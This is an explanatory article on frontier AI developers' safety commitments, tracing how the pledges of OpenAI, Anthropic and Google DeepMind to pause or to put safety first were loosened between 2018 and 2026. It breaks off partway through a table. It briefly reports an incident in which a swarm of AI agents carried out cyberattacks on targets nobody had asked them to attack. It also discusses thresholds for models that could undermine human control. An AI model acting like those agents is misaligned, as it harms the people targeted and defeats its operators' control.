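# Frontier AI developers whose strategies make no safety-first development commitment

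## What counts as a safety-first development commitment?

A safety-first development commitment is a developer's public statement that it will keep safety ahead of capability, or that it will slow or stop development, or withhold a model, when safety falls behind. Capability here means what a model can do, and safety means the work of making sure that the model does what people intend and that nobody can easily use it to cause serious harm. Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the most capable level of the day. Several have said publicly that AI could do catastrophic harm and have published explanations of why they build it anyway. Some of these explanations include a safety-first development commitment.

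OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, both built their public identities on saying that safety should come before capability or keep pace with it, and both have since loosened their promises.

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory led by Demis Hassabis, makes the Gemini models and talks about building responsibly. Meta released its Llama models with open weights, trained parameters that anyone could download, run and modify, and argued that openness was safer. Elon Musk started xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, in 2023 to build a truth-seeking AI. Safe Superintelligence (SSI), co-founded in 2024 by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, aims to build AI far beyond human ability without selling products along the way. SSI says its safety work will stay ahead of its AI's capabilities, so the difference between these four companies and the other two is one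 of degree.

### Why the order matters

Engineers usually make a technology safer by studying its failures, as when car crashes led to better brakes. People who worry about advanced AI think this method could stop working. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) illustrates the reason with chess, where a novice can't spot a grandmaster's bad moves. Similarly, if a developer builds a system more competent than the people checking it, and the system pursues the wrong goals, they may not notice in time. Anthropic also worried that rapid progress would disrupt economies and the balance of power between countries, making careful work harder. Both arguments support having the checking methods ready before the systems that need checking, though neither shows that disaster is likely, and Anthropic conceded that its whole picture might be "completely wrongheaded".

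The general version of this idea is called differential technological development, and it comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Existential Risks*, his 2002 paper, argues that probably nobody can prevent a technology with large commercial potential, because bans get violated and with some technologies a single violation is enough to defeat the ban. People can still influence how fast technologies arrive, and perhaps in what order. Bostrom therefore proposed holding back dangerous technologies and bringing forward beneficial ones, particularly any that make other technologies less dangerous. In biology that would mean speeding up work on vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors while delaying biological weapons.

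Allan Dafoe, who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, used the seatbelt as a more everyday example in a 2025 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. A seatbelt doesn't require a combustion engine, so somebody could have invented it before the car and had it ready when cars spread, rather than decades later.

*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes safety, defensive and substitute technologies. Safety technologies modify the dangerous thing itself, as a seatbelt modifies a car. Defensive technologies, such as vaccines, reduce the risk without changing its source. Substitute technologies deliver a similar benefit at less risk, as wind power can in place of coal. Much of what AI companies call safety work changes the model itself, so it is safety technology in this sense.

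Dafoe, who co-wrote that paper, thinks the idea underlies the whole field of AI safety, but he questions how often anyone can act on it. Doing so requires seeing two workable paths, predicting where each leads, and advancing the better one in a way that others aren't already. The market may also supply a good deal of safety anyway, since an assistant that ignores its instructions is a bad product. His example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the model is trained towards the ones they prefer. Researchers worried about AI safety helped to develop it, perhaps a couple of years before customers would have demanded it. The method also made AI more useful and valuable, which those researchers may not have wanted to hurry. Dafoe still considers safety research a very good bet, but he would direct extra effort to problems the market won't solve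 in time, such as a system that hides its bad goals.

OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) called it a "false dichotomy" to discuss safety and capability separately, because the company's best safety work had come from its most capable models. OpenAI still wanted the ratio of safety progress to capability progress to rise, but it gave no way to measure that ratio, so an outsider can't tell whether safety is ahead, behind or level.

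In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) argued that timing matters even if every possible technology eventually gets built, since a shorter gap between a weapon and its defence leaves less time for things to go wrong. But even where people can apply the principle, buying time doesn't help much if the defence always remains harder to build than the weapon.

The principle also doesn't require going slowly on AI. In the 2002 paper, Bostrom put superintelligence on his list of technologies to promote. He reasoned that humanity would have to face its dangers sooner or later, and that having it early would help with other threats, such as self-replicating nanotechnology.

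### How the idea reached the companies

Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford brought these ideas to people who ran AI companies or soon would. According to the institute's *FHI Final Report*, Hassabis spoke at its January 2011 conference, when DeepMind was new, and an early manuscript of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* circulated among attendees. Brundage noted in his 2015 review, *Taking Superintelligence Seriously*, that Musk and Bill Gates had both recommended the book, which came out in 2014.

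In 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman also recommended it in *Machine intelligence, part 1*, calling it the best thing he had seen on the subject. In *Machine intelligence, part 2*, he wanted regulation that would "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys", and he thanked Amodei, later of Anthropic, for reading drafts. Dafoe joined the Oxford institute in 2017 to set up its AI governance programme, which became the Centre for the Governance of AI; the Oxford Martin School's profile page, *Allan Dafoe*, lists him as the centre's founding director. By 2023, Anthropic was saying that a key goal was to "differentially accelerate" its own safety research. These links show contact and a shared vocabulary, but not that the principle influenced anyone's decisions.

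Altman also changed the idea of differential technological development. Bostrom mostly ranked technologies, with an exception for advances by countries "we identify as responsible", whereas Altman ranked people. If the good guys should go first, any company that considers itself careful has a reason to build faster. OpenAI drew that conclusion in its 2018 Charter, writing that to have influence, it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities". A company can therefore sincerely believe in differential technological development without promising anything.

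### Four kinds of text

The type of text a company has published matters. Mission statements, strategy arguments, conditional promises and safety frameworks often appear on the same page, but they bind the company to very different degrees.

A mission statement gives a purpose. OpenAI's Charter says its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, "benefits all of humanity". It is hard to think of an act that would plainly break this. The company can also reword its mission. Gioino (2026) reported in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* that the word "safely" disappeared when OpenAI restructured into a for-profit.

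A strategy argument is a company's explanation of why it acts as it does. In its essay, for example, Anthropic argues that a company that cares about safety has to work with frontier models, because some dangers may appear only in very capable models and some safety methods work only on large ones. The argument may be right, but Anthropic could change its mind about it without breaking a promise. Anthropic evidently saw the difference between an argument and a commitment, because it said in the same essay that it planned to make "externally legible commitments" later, under which it would develop models past a certain capability only if it could meet safety standards.

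A conditional promise commits the company to do something if a stated event occurs. In its Charter, OpenAI wrote that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, "we commit to stop competing with and start assisting this project". It suggested a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a trigger. OpenAI left itself to judge which projects qualify, and heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* describes the company's April 2026 principles as shifting focus away from the Charter. Still, unlike the mission, this clause is specific enough that a reader can picture OpenAI breaking it.

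A safety framework is the most detailed of these texts. It lists dangerous capability levels and the safeguards the company will require at each. A capability threshold is the level at which extra safeguards become necessary. OpenAI's framework, for example, sets one at the point where a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, and OpenAI commits not to deploy such a model until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, the non-profit that introduced the idea of such frameworks, compared twelve published ones. Nine set conditions for halting a release, eight set conditions for halting development, and all twelve allowed for later revision.

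The verb a developer uses in its safety policy can matter more than whether it has a policy. METR compared versions of these policies, several of which the companies have since replaced. Meta, which is not known for putting safety first, wrote that "we will stop development" if a model reached its critical risk threshold and no mitigation worked. xAI described thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize". METR therefore counted Meta among the eight companies with conditions for halting development and left xAI out.

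Some people who work on safety inside the companies think outsiders care too much about such promises. Rohin Shah, who heads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, told the podcast host Rob Wiblin in December 2025 that the safety community should stop chasing commitments and pre-release tests and put its effort into expert oversight and governance instead. Shah's advice calls for some caution because he works for a company that would have to keep the commitments, but he is also well placed to know how much difference they make.

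### Four tests

Four questions help to measure how far a statement ties a company down, whichever kind of text it comes from.

1. Ranking: does the company put safety ahead of capability when the two conflict?
2. Trigger: does it name an event that obliges it to act?
3. Cost: does it accept a loss, such as a late release or customers who go elsewhere?
4. Outside check: can people who don't work there find out whether it kept its word?

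A developer might say something familiar like "We build AI responsibly." A stricter statement would be "If tests show that a model gives a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon, we will not release it until outside testers have tried and failed to break its safeguards and have published their report, even if a competitor releases first."

| Test | "We build AI responsibly" | The stricter sentence |
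|---|---|---|
| Ranking | No: a company could race ahead and still call itself responsible | Yes: release waits for the safeguards |
| Trigger | None | Substantial help to a novice making a biological weapon |
| Cost | None | Possibly losing the lead to a competitor |
| Outside check | None | A published report by outside testers |

The company may mean the short sentence sincerely, but the sentence fails because no conduct would clearly contradict it. The long one passes all four tests but still has gaps. It covers release but not training, so the company could keep building a more dangerous model and using it in-house. "Substantial" leaves room for argument, and the company presumably picks the testers. If its lawyers changed the last six words to "unless a competitor releases first", the sentence would become a conditional pause, a promise of restraint that holds only while competitors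 also show restraint. That promise lapses exactly when keeping it would hurt the company most. A company can also make a commitment that passes every test and then break it.

### Rules from outside the companies

Governments have tried to fill some of the gaps in the companies' own documents, but whether this has changed how the companies act is disputed. In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made voluntary commitments at the White House. One was to have people inside and outside the company test models before release. The commitments themselves set no penalty for breaking them.

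At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, agreeing to publish safety frameworks. Four more joined later. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of these frameworks, lists six signatories that had not published one, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI.

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which became law in 2025, requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework. A developer that breaks its own framework can therefore violate state law, although each developer still chooses its own thresholds. Companies can voluntarily sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, also from 2025, to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that their model has not reached.

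## What did OpenAI and Anthropic promise, and how much of it still stands?

OpenAI and Anthropic each made an early promise that could have forced it to stop. In 2018 OpenAI promised that, under certain conditions, it would stop competing to build AGI and help a safety-conscious competitor build it instead. In 2023 Anthropic promised not to train or release dangerous models until it had safeguards to match. OpenAI's promise stayed on its website, but the company now describes itself with newer principles that omit the promise. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, and its commitments to delay now depend on what its competitors do.

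### OpenAI's offer to drop out

In the Charter's section on long-term safety, OpenAI committed to doing the research needed to make AGI safe and to getting other developers to adopt that research. It included the stop-and-assist clause because it feared that the last stage of development would become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions".

Suppose two companies are a few weeks apart, and each would like to spend two more months on testing. Neither can do that without giving up the lead. If one drops out and has its researchers work for the other, the remaining company can take the two months. OpenAI made an unusual written offer to be the one that drops out.

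But OpenAI left the details of the offer to "case-by-case agreements" and gave the two-year trigger only as an example of what a typical condition might be. The clause also suits a race between two companies better than one between five. If OpenAI joined Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI would still be competing, and the combined team might have little more time than before.

### The mission in the tax returns

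As a non-profit, OpenAI has to describe its mission in its yearly US tax return, and the tax authority can use that description to judge whether it still deserves its exemption. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) traces the wording from 2016 to 2024. OpenAI first wrote that it wanted to "help the world build safe AI technology". In 2021 it said it would "develop and responsibly deploy safe AI technology" itself, and in 2022 it added that its AI would benefit humanity "safely". In the 2024 return OpenAI cut the statement to one sentence about ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. The statement no longer mentioned safety or said that OpenAI was "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return".

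OpenAI's removal of "safely" from the mission statement in its tax return is probably less significant than it looks. The remaining sentence is almost word for word the mission in the 2018 Charter, which didn't contain "safely" either, and none of the earlier versions committed OpenAI to any specific action. But the Charter follows its mission with a section on safety, and the tax return now has no comparable language.

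### Is the Charter still in force?

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained 20 concessions before agreeing not to object. According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), one concession was that the new company must adopt the Charter as the principles by which it pursues its mission. The campaign, which had criticised the original plan, welcomed this as a renewed promise to stop and assist. It also pointed out that the promise wouldn't be legally binding unless OpenAI put it in the company's certificate of incorporation, which OpenAI hadn't done.

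Some of the other concessions are stronger. On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A committee of the non-profit's board can halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. Senior executives must also be available to meet the attorneys general's offices at least once a quarter. But as Not For Private Gain noted, all but one of the directors sat on both boards, so the non-profit's directors would largely be overseeing themselves.

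Six months later, OpenAI published a different list of principles in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026): democratisation, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. Safety comes up mainly under resilience. Altman expects periods in which OpenAI will have to work with governments, international agencies and other AGI developers to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further with our work". OpenAI would then continue its own work, whereas the Charter had it helping another developer finish building AGI. Altman's statement is more a forecast than a promise, because he named no event that would start such a period and nobody who would decide that it was over.

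He presented this as an expansion of iterative deployment, OpenAI's strategy of releasing successive models to the public so that the company and society learn from each. He promised to err on the side of caution when the evidence is uncertain and to relax constraints as more evidence comes in. He could also imagine times when OpenAI would have to limit its users' freedom somewhat for the sake of resilience. These statements allow OpenAI to put safety first but don't commit it to doing so.

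OpenAI's Charter page still carried the stop-and-assist clause in June 2026, although some press reports took the April text to mean that OpenAI had deleted it. But Altman didn't mention the Charter in *Our principles*, and in its public policy agenda that June, OpenAI (2026) named the five new principles as the ones guiding its work. So OpenAI hasn't withdrawn the old promise, but it hasn't given it any visible role either. Altman also wrote that OpenAI would be transparent about when, how and why its operating principles change, and explaining the clause's current status would be a good first step.

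### When a competitor is careless

In the April 2025 version of its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI said it might lower the safeguards it requires if another developer released a model with dangerous capabilities and no comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that this had happened and judge that lowering its safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to publicly acknowledge the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

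A reasonable argument for this is that OpenAI prevents less harm by blocking help with a biological weapon if anyone can get the same help from a competitor's unprotected model. But if several companies reason this way, they can all gradually weaken their safeguards while each stays slightly more careful than the least careful developer. OpenAI's last condition slows this decline but doesn't stop it.

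The clause is consistent with the Charter, because the Charter covers a careful competitor and the framework covers a careless one. Still, in 2018 OpenAI promised to respond to competition by dropping out of the race, and by 2025 it had also given itself the option to continue with weaker safeguards.

### Why Anthropic wanted to be at the frontier

Anthropic never offered to drop out of the competition to build advanced AI. In its 2023 essay *Core views on AI safety*, it argued that safety researchers need access to the most capable models and accepted that it would have to build such models itself. It also allowed that making advanced AI safe might be impossible, in which case it saw its job as gathering the evidence and warning others.

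The second half of the case concerns influence over other companies, which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls a "Race to the Top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that when a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few such conversations, he wrote, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes exert the same kind of pressure.

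This only works well for a company that others want to match, so Anthropic has a reason to stay in front. Amodei admitted that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. His evidence that the benefit outweighs the harm is mostly his own experience, and it's hard to see how anyone could measure what the industry would look like without Anthropic. The argument also gives Anthropic a reason to resist any promise that could threaten its lead, which became important when the company revised its policy.

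### The original Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic published its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It grouped the required safeguards into sets called AI Safety Levels, which became stricter as models became more capable. ASL-2 applied to the models available at the time, and ASL-3 added stronger protection against misuse and against theft of the model's weights. Anthropic (2026) said it had deliberately left the levels above ASL-3 largely undefined, hoping to define them once it knew more.

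Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) summed up the company's original promise as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless its safeguards would keep the risks below acceptable levels. Under that promise, Anthropic had to delay training if the safeguards weren't ready. Of the promises either company made, this one came closest to passing the four tests.

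Anthropic had already adjusted the details before 2026. In October 2024 it downgraded one threshold, for models able to copy themselves and survive on their own, to a "checkpoint" that required more tests but no longer automatically required stricter safeguards. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. In May 2025, the month it first activated ASL-3, it stopped requiring the ASL-3 security standard to prevent theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic gave reasons for each change, and some are persuasive, such as its view that the self-copying abilities it had first worried about didn't justify ASL-3 safeguards. None of these revisions removed the basic rule that safeguards come before training and release.

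### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) removed it. The company split its safety measures into those it plans to carry out whatever others do and a more ambitious set it recommends to the whole industry. It wrote of the second set that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Two commitments to delay, set out in an appendix, are what remains of Anthropic's promise to pause. They apply only to "highly capable" models, which in version 3.0 meant models able to compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one year. What Anthropic must do about such a model depends on its competitors.

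| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic is ahead, with "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model" | To delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead" |
| Anthropic has "strong evidence" that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can show that catastrophic risk is contained | To match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and to delay until it does |
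| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make "a significant effort" to match it, though not necessarily to delay |
| A competitor is close and can't show that its model is safe | No commitment to delay |

The last row is the most important one, though it is inferred from the others and doesn't appear in the policy. It describes an ordinary race, in which somebody careless is near the front. OpenAI expected safety to suffer in such a race when it wrote its Charter in 2018, and Anthropic has no obligation to slow down in one. Anthropic also has no obligation to slow down if it can't tell how far along its competitors are or how good their safeguards are, because neither of the first two commitments then applies.

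Anthropic defended the change as a response to a collective action problem, in which each party acts sensibly on its own but the result is bad for everyone. It argued that the danger to the world depends on what all developers do. If one paused while the others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic conceded that this situation hadn't arisen yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

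Anthropic gave three more practical reasons in its announcement:

- Its tests had turned out to be less decisive than it expected. Its models could pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, which meant that it could no longer argue that the risk was low. But the tests didn't prove that the risk was high either, and longer laboratory studies finished only after more powerful models had come out.
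- Governments had moved slowly, and US politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth.
- Some of the safeguards needed at higher levels might be impossible for one company. Anthropic cited a RAND report in which the strongest security standard, meant to stop the world's best state hackers, was "currently not possible".

Anthropic could have technically kept its old promise by defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely enough to make compliance easy. It said this would have undermined the spirit of the policy, and it deserves some credit for changing the rule openly instead.

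Critics answered that moving from an unconditional promise to a conditional one is a huge change. If Anthropic had meant to bind itself only when others did, it could have written that in 2023. The collective action problem was already known, since OpenAI had described the same race in 2018. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, outside reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's safety index accused Anthropic, OpenAI and two other companies of "moving the goalposts" by weakening or dropping earlier commitments to pause. The institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI risk, so its reviewers were unlikely to approve, but in Anthropic's case the policy texts support the accusation.

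Anthropic's argument also has a weakness on its own terms. In 2023 the company hoped that reaching a capability threshold would help persuade governments and competitors to act. A company that stops selling a profitable product gives them a much stronger signal than one that publishes a warning and carries on. By dropping its promise to pause alone, Anthropic lost some of its ability to bring about the collective action it says it needs. Others might not have followed, though, and the slow response of governments up to then suggests that Anthropic had grounds for doubt.

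### The revisions since

In April 2026 Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought appropriate. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, states that the company "would strongly consider pausing" even in cases outside the appendix. This adds a stated intention but no obligation, since every company is already free to pause.

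The July version also changed what counts as a highly capable model. A model now qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also met if AI progress doubles in speed, probably because of automated research, and looks likely to accelerate further. Steady progress doesn't count, even if it would have been far slower without AI. Anthropic admitted that this threshold had been hard to define precisely. Two months later, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. If progress has doubled in speed and looks likely to accelerate further, Anthropic's models would count as highly capable even if they couldn't yet replace its researchers.

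The new policy improves on the old one in one respect, by making it easier to find out what Anthropic is doing. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months that explains the danger from its models and why it thinks the benefits justify that danger. If the company relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the danger from other developers' models, the report needs approval from its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps to choose the board. Anthropic must get an outside review when it heavily redacts a report that covers a highly capable model. Since April the trust has also been able to request a review at other times and has had to approve the reviewers. These rules don't give the reviewers power to stop what Anthropic is doing.

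### How the texts do on the four tests

For OpenAI, the table's later column combines *Our principles*, the 2025 Preparedness Framework and the restructuring terms, because no single document has replaced the Charter.

| Test | OpenAI, 2018 | OpenAI, 2025–26 | Anthropic, 2023 | Anthropic, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking | Partly: safety comes before competing in one situation | Partly: directors must put the mission before profit in safety decisions | Yes: safeguards come before training and release | Partly: only for highly capable models, and only in some competitive situations |
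| Trigger | A careful project close to AGI, in OpenAI's judgement | Capability thresholds in the framework, none in the principles | Capability thresholds | A highly capable model, plus evidence about competitors |
| Cost | Giving up the race | Holding back a model, with looser rules if a competitor is careless | Pausing, whatever competitors do | Delay while well ahead, or until it matches careful competitors |
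| Outside check | None | Oversight by two attorneys general | Weak: Anthropic judged its own tests | Risk Reports, with outside review in some cases |

Both companies now accept more scrutiny than they did at first, and both have reduced what their promises might require them to give up. These changes may be connected, because companies can more easily let outsiders check a promise that is unlikely to require much sacrifice. However, pressure from regulators explains at least part of OpenAI's change.

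### Promises to slow down together

In 2026 both companies also began to talk about slowing the whole industry, starting from different positions. Chan and O'Brien (2026), in *Anthropic Urges Industry Coordination to Allow for a 'Pause' in AI Development*, reported in June that Anthropic wanted the leading companies to work out a coordinated way to pause, so that the world would have the option. A day earlier, OpenAI had argued that democratic governments must set the rules and that private companies shouldn't do so alone.

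By September they sounded much closer. In the first of his two essays on pacing, Amodei wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly. He cited the acceleration and an incident in which a swarm of AI agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack. He said pacing means taking enough time to make models safe and having outsiders confirm it, and "does not mean halting model training".

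His plan had three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Then companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with government help, because some agreements between competitors raise legal problems. Finally, democracies would seek agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step alone and made the other two depend on coordination.

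The plan also limits how far anyone should slow down. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Amodei thought democracies could slow by no more than the lead US companies have over China. He argued that Chinese projects would pull ahead if they slowed any further. If the lead is six months, safety researchers can get at most roughly six extra months.

Altman publicly agreed the same day that "we need to pace the frontier". According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), he said OpenAI would bring in outside evaluators too, and that it didn't have to wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law before working on safety. Later that month, Stanciuc's *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (2026) reported that he had called any level of catastrophic AI risk unacceptable and asked for global standards.

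David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared both companies to slow down without waiting for the government, Berkowitz reported, and said that refusing would show they only wanted regulation that suited them. His motives may be political, but he identified the weak point in their position. Either company could slow its own work at any time, and neither named a speed that it would keep to while others went faster.

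The use of embedded evaluators is the part of the plan that has progressed most. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* introduced four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, that were starting to assess the company's model alignment, safeguards and monitoring. Amodei wrote the same month that Anthropic had also begun working with embedded evaluators. Embedded evaluators can check whether a company ran the tests it said it would run. To check a promise to slow down, they would also need a number to compare with the company's actual pace.

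Amodei went some way towards that in his second essay by proposing a legal speed limit to prevent AI from taking over its own development completely. At the end of November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people and offered a starting point for shared safety standards.

In December, Betz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* that Amodei would support a full pause only if it were a verifiable global freeze that included China. Weeks earlier, Amodei had called pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", so he presumably doesn't expect anyone to meet that condition soon.

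Amodei did make one promise in the second essay that doesn't depend on competitors. He believes AI can be built safely, and he wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. But the promise depends on Anthropic changing its own mind, and Amodei gave no test for when it should. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complained that Amodei tends to assert, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. If so, outsiders have little way of knowing what evidence would make Anthropic stop.

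## What does Google DeepMind say in place of a promise to put safety first?

Google DeepMind says it builds AI responsibly, and it has a safety framework for deciding whether a model is safe enough to release. It never made a promise as strong as Anthropic's original one. In 2024, Google wrote that it would pause, or take other precautions, if a model became dangerous before the safeguards were ready. It weakened that sentence in February 2025 and dropped it that September. Under the current framework, someone at Google must approve a dangerous model before its release, but Google can keep developing the model as long as it judges the model secure enough.

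### From "solve intelligence" to "responsibly"

Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. For years the company said its mission was to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else. That mission didn't mention safety, though the founders took the dangers of AI seriously. Google DeepMind's mission is now to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity, and on its website the company says its staff are working to build AI "safely and responsibly".

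The newer wording at least acknowledges that there are irresponsible ways to build AI, but it fails all four tests.

In *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), Google DeepMind wrote about getting "the balance right between mitigating risks and fostering access and innovation". Balancing safety against other goals is different from putting it first. Suppose another month of testing would slightly reduce a serious risk but delay a useful product. A company that puts safety first has to do the extra testing, whereas a company that balances safety against access and innovation can decide either way and still say it acted responsibly.

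Tom Lue, Google DeepMind's general counsel and head of governance, gave another version in Semafor's *Google releases new AI safety framework* (2025). He argued that because the company is at the forefront of capabilities, "we have to be at the forefront on the responsibility safety side". Lue treats safety as a duty that comes with being ahead, whereas Anthropic reasons that it needs frontier models because it cares about safety. Lue didn't say what Google would do if its safety work fell behind.

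### The conditions of the 2014 sale

DeepMind tried to set limits on Google when Google bought it in January 2014 for a reported £400 million. The technology news site The Information reported at the time that Google had agreed to set up an ethics board. Hassabis later said that the terms also ruled out military and intelligence uses of DeepMind's technology. That second condition was much more specific than either mission statement.

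But the companies didn't publish the terms, and Google didn't say who sat on the board. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that DeepMind had spent years negotiating for a more independent legal structure, until Google ended the talks. Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory, Google Brain, in 2023.

Google's 2018 AI Principles publicly ruled out building AI for weapons. Google removed that pledge in February 2025, and Hassabis co-wrote the post announcing the new principles, arguing that democracies should lead in AI. He may have sincerely changed his mind as the world changed. Still, DeepMind's founders had negotiated their conditions privately with Google alone, so outsiders could not read or enforce them.

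### How Google decides whether a model is safe enough

Google's current framework, *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (17 April 2026), is built around critical capability levels, its name for capability thresholds. Each level is the minimum capability at which a model without added safeguards opens a foreseeable route to severe harm. For example, a model reaches the cyber level when it helps enough with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale.

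Version 3.1 also introduced tracked capability levels, which are lower thresholds for harm that is significant but not severe. One covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The other covers models with enough stealth and situational awareness that Google can't rule out that they could seriously undermine human control.

The process has five steps:

1. Google identifies the risks and works out how each could happen. It currently covers the weapons above, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and models that speed up AI research or act against their operators' intentions.
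2. It assesses what the model could do without safeguards. Before the first external release of a new frontier model, it runs early-warning tests, giving the model tools and extra computing power to bring out its full ability. An alert threshold just below each critical level gives Google time to prepare.
3. It adds safeguards. Security measures stop people from stealing or altering the model's weights. Deployment safeguards, such as training the model to refuse and monitoring its users, make the released model harder to misuse.
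4. It assesses the risk that remains. For a model at a critical level, this includes a safety case, a written argument that the safeguards have reduced severe risk to an acceptable level.
5. It decides whether to accept the remaining risk. An external release can go ahead only after the "appropriate governance function" has approved it.

Suppose testers find that a new model can break into well-defended networks and has reached the cyber level. Google would train it to refuse to help with such attacks, have people try to trick it into complying, and write the safety case. If the model could still be tricked too easily, the reviewers should block the release. This restriction makes the framework stricter than the word "responsibly" alone.

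Google sets no number for an acceptable level of risk, and it concedes that its assessments often involve "some level of subjective analysis". It also doesn't name the people who decide. In *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI welcomed the update's earlier thresholds and stronger security but called its new governance section thin. The section doesn't explain who can block a release or what happens when teams disagree. The centre isn't hostile to the framework, since its founding director, Dafoe, helped lead work on earlier versions.

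### Where the framework leaves room

In the introduction to version 3.1, Google warns that certain safeguards would effectively protect society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". It doesn't list all of these safeguards, but it makes the same point about its recommended security levels. If Google guards its weights well and a competitor with an equally capable model doesn't, a thief can steal the competitor's weights instead.

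For models that could fully automate its AI researchers' work, Google recommends a very high level of security and stresses that the whole field must adopt it. Google doesn't say that it will wait for others before protecting its own models, but it could later use that point as a reason for doing less.

Google also requires safeguards against misuse only for external release, not for internal use or further development. A sensible reason for this is that a model that could help a terrorist can't do so while it stays on Google's servers and only Google's staff can use it. Security is what matters at that stage, and Google does make it a condition of further development.

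But Google can meet the security condition either by reaching the recommended level or by otherwise judging its security adequate, for instance because it matches the security of similar models elsewhere. If safeguards against misuse aren't ready, Google must delay the release but may keep making the model more capable. For models that could speed up AI research or undermine human control, Google also requires deployment safeguards before high-risk internal uses, such as automating its own AI research, but not before further development.

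The third source of flexibility is that Google may consider competitors' models when deciding whether to release its own. It reasons that if other public models are equally capable and have few safeguards, releasing its own probably adds little risk. Unlike OpenAI's similar clause, Google's doesn't require the company to disclose that it relied on this comparison or to stay more careful than the competitor.

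This comparison applies to misuse. Google doesn't list it among the factors for judging deployment safeguards on models that could automate AI research or undermine human control. That makes sense, because a competitor's uncontrolled system doesn't make Google's any safer.

### How the pause disappeared

Google went further in its first framework, *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (May 2024). It said that if a model reached the warning thresholds before its safeguards were ready, the company "would put on hold further deployment or development, or implement additional protocols". The second option allowed Google to avoid a pause, since more precise tests could count as an additional protocol. Still, the stated aim was that no model should reach a critical level without appropriate security, or be released at that level without appropriate deployment safeguards.

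Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) made a hold something that the response "may involve". Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025) no longer includes that sentence.

| Version | If safeguards aren't ready in time | When Google requires safeguards against misuse |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, May 2024 | Google would pause release or development, or add other protocols | Before deployment |
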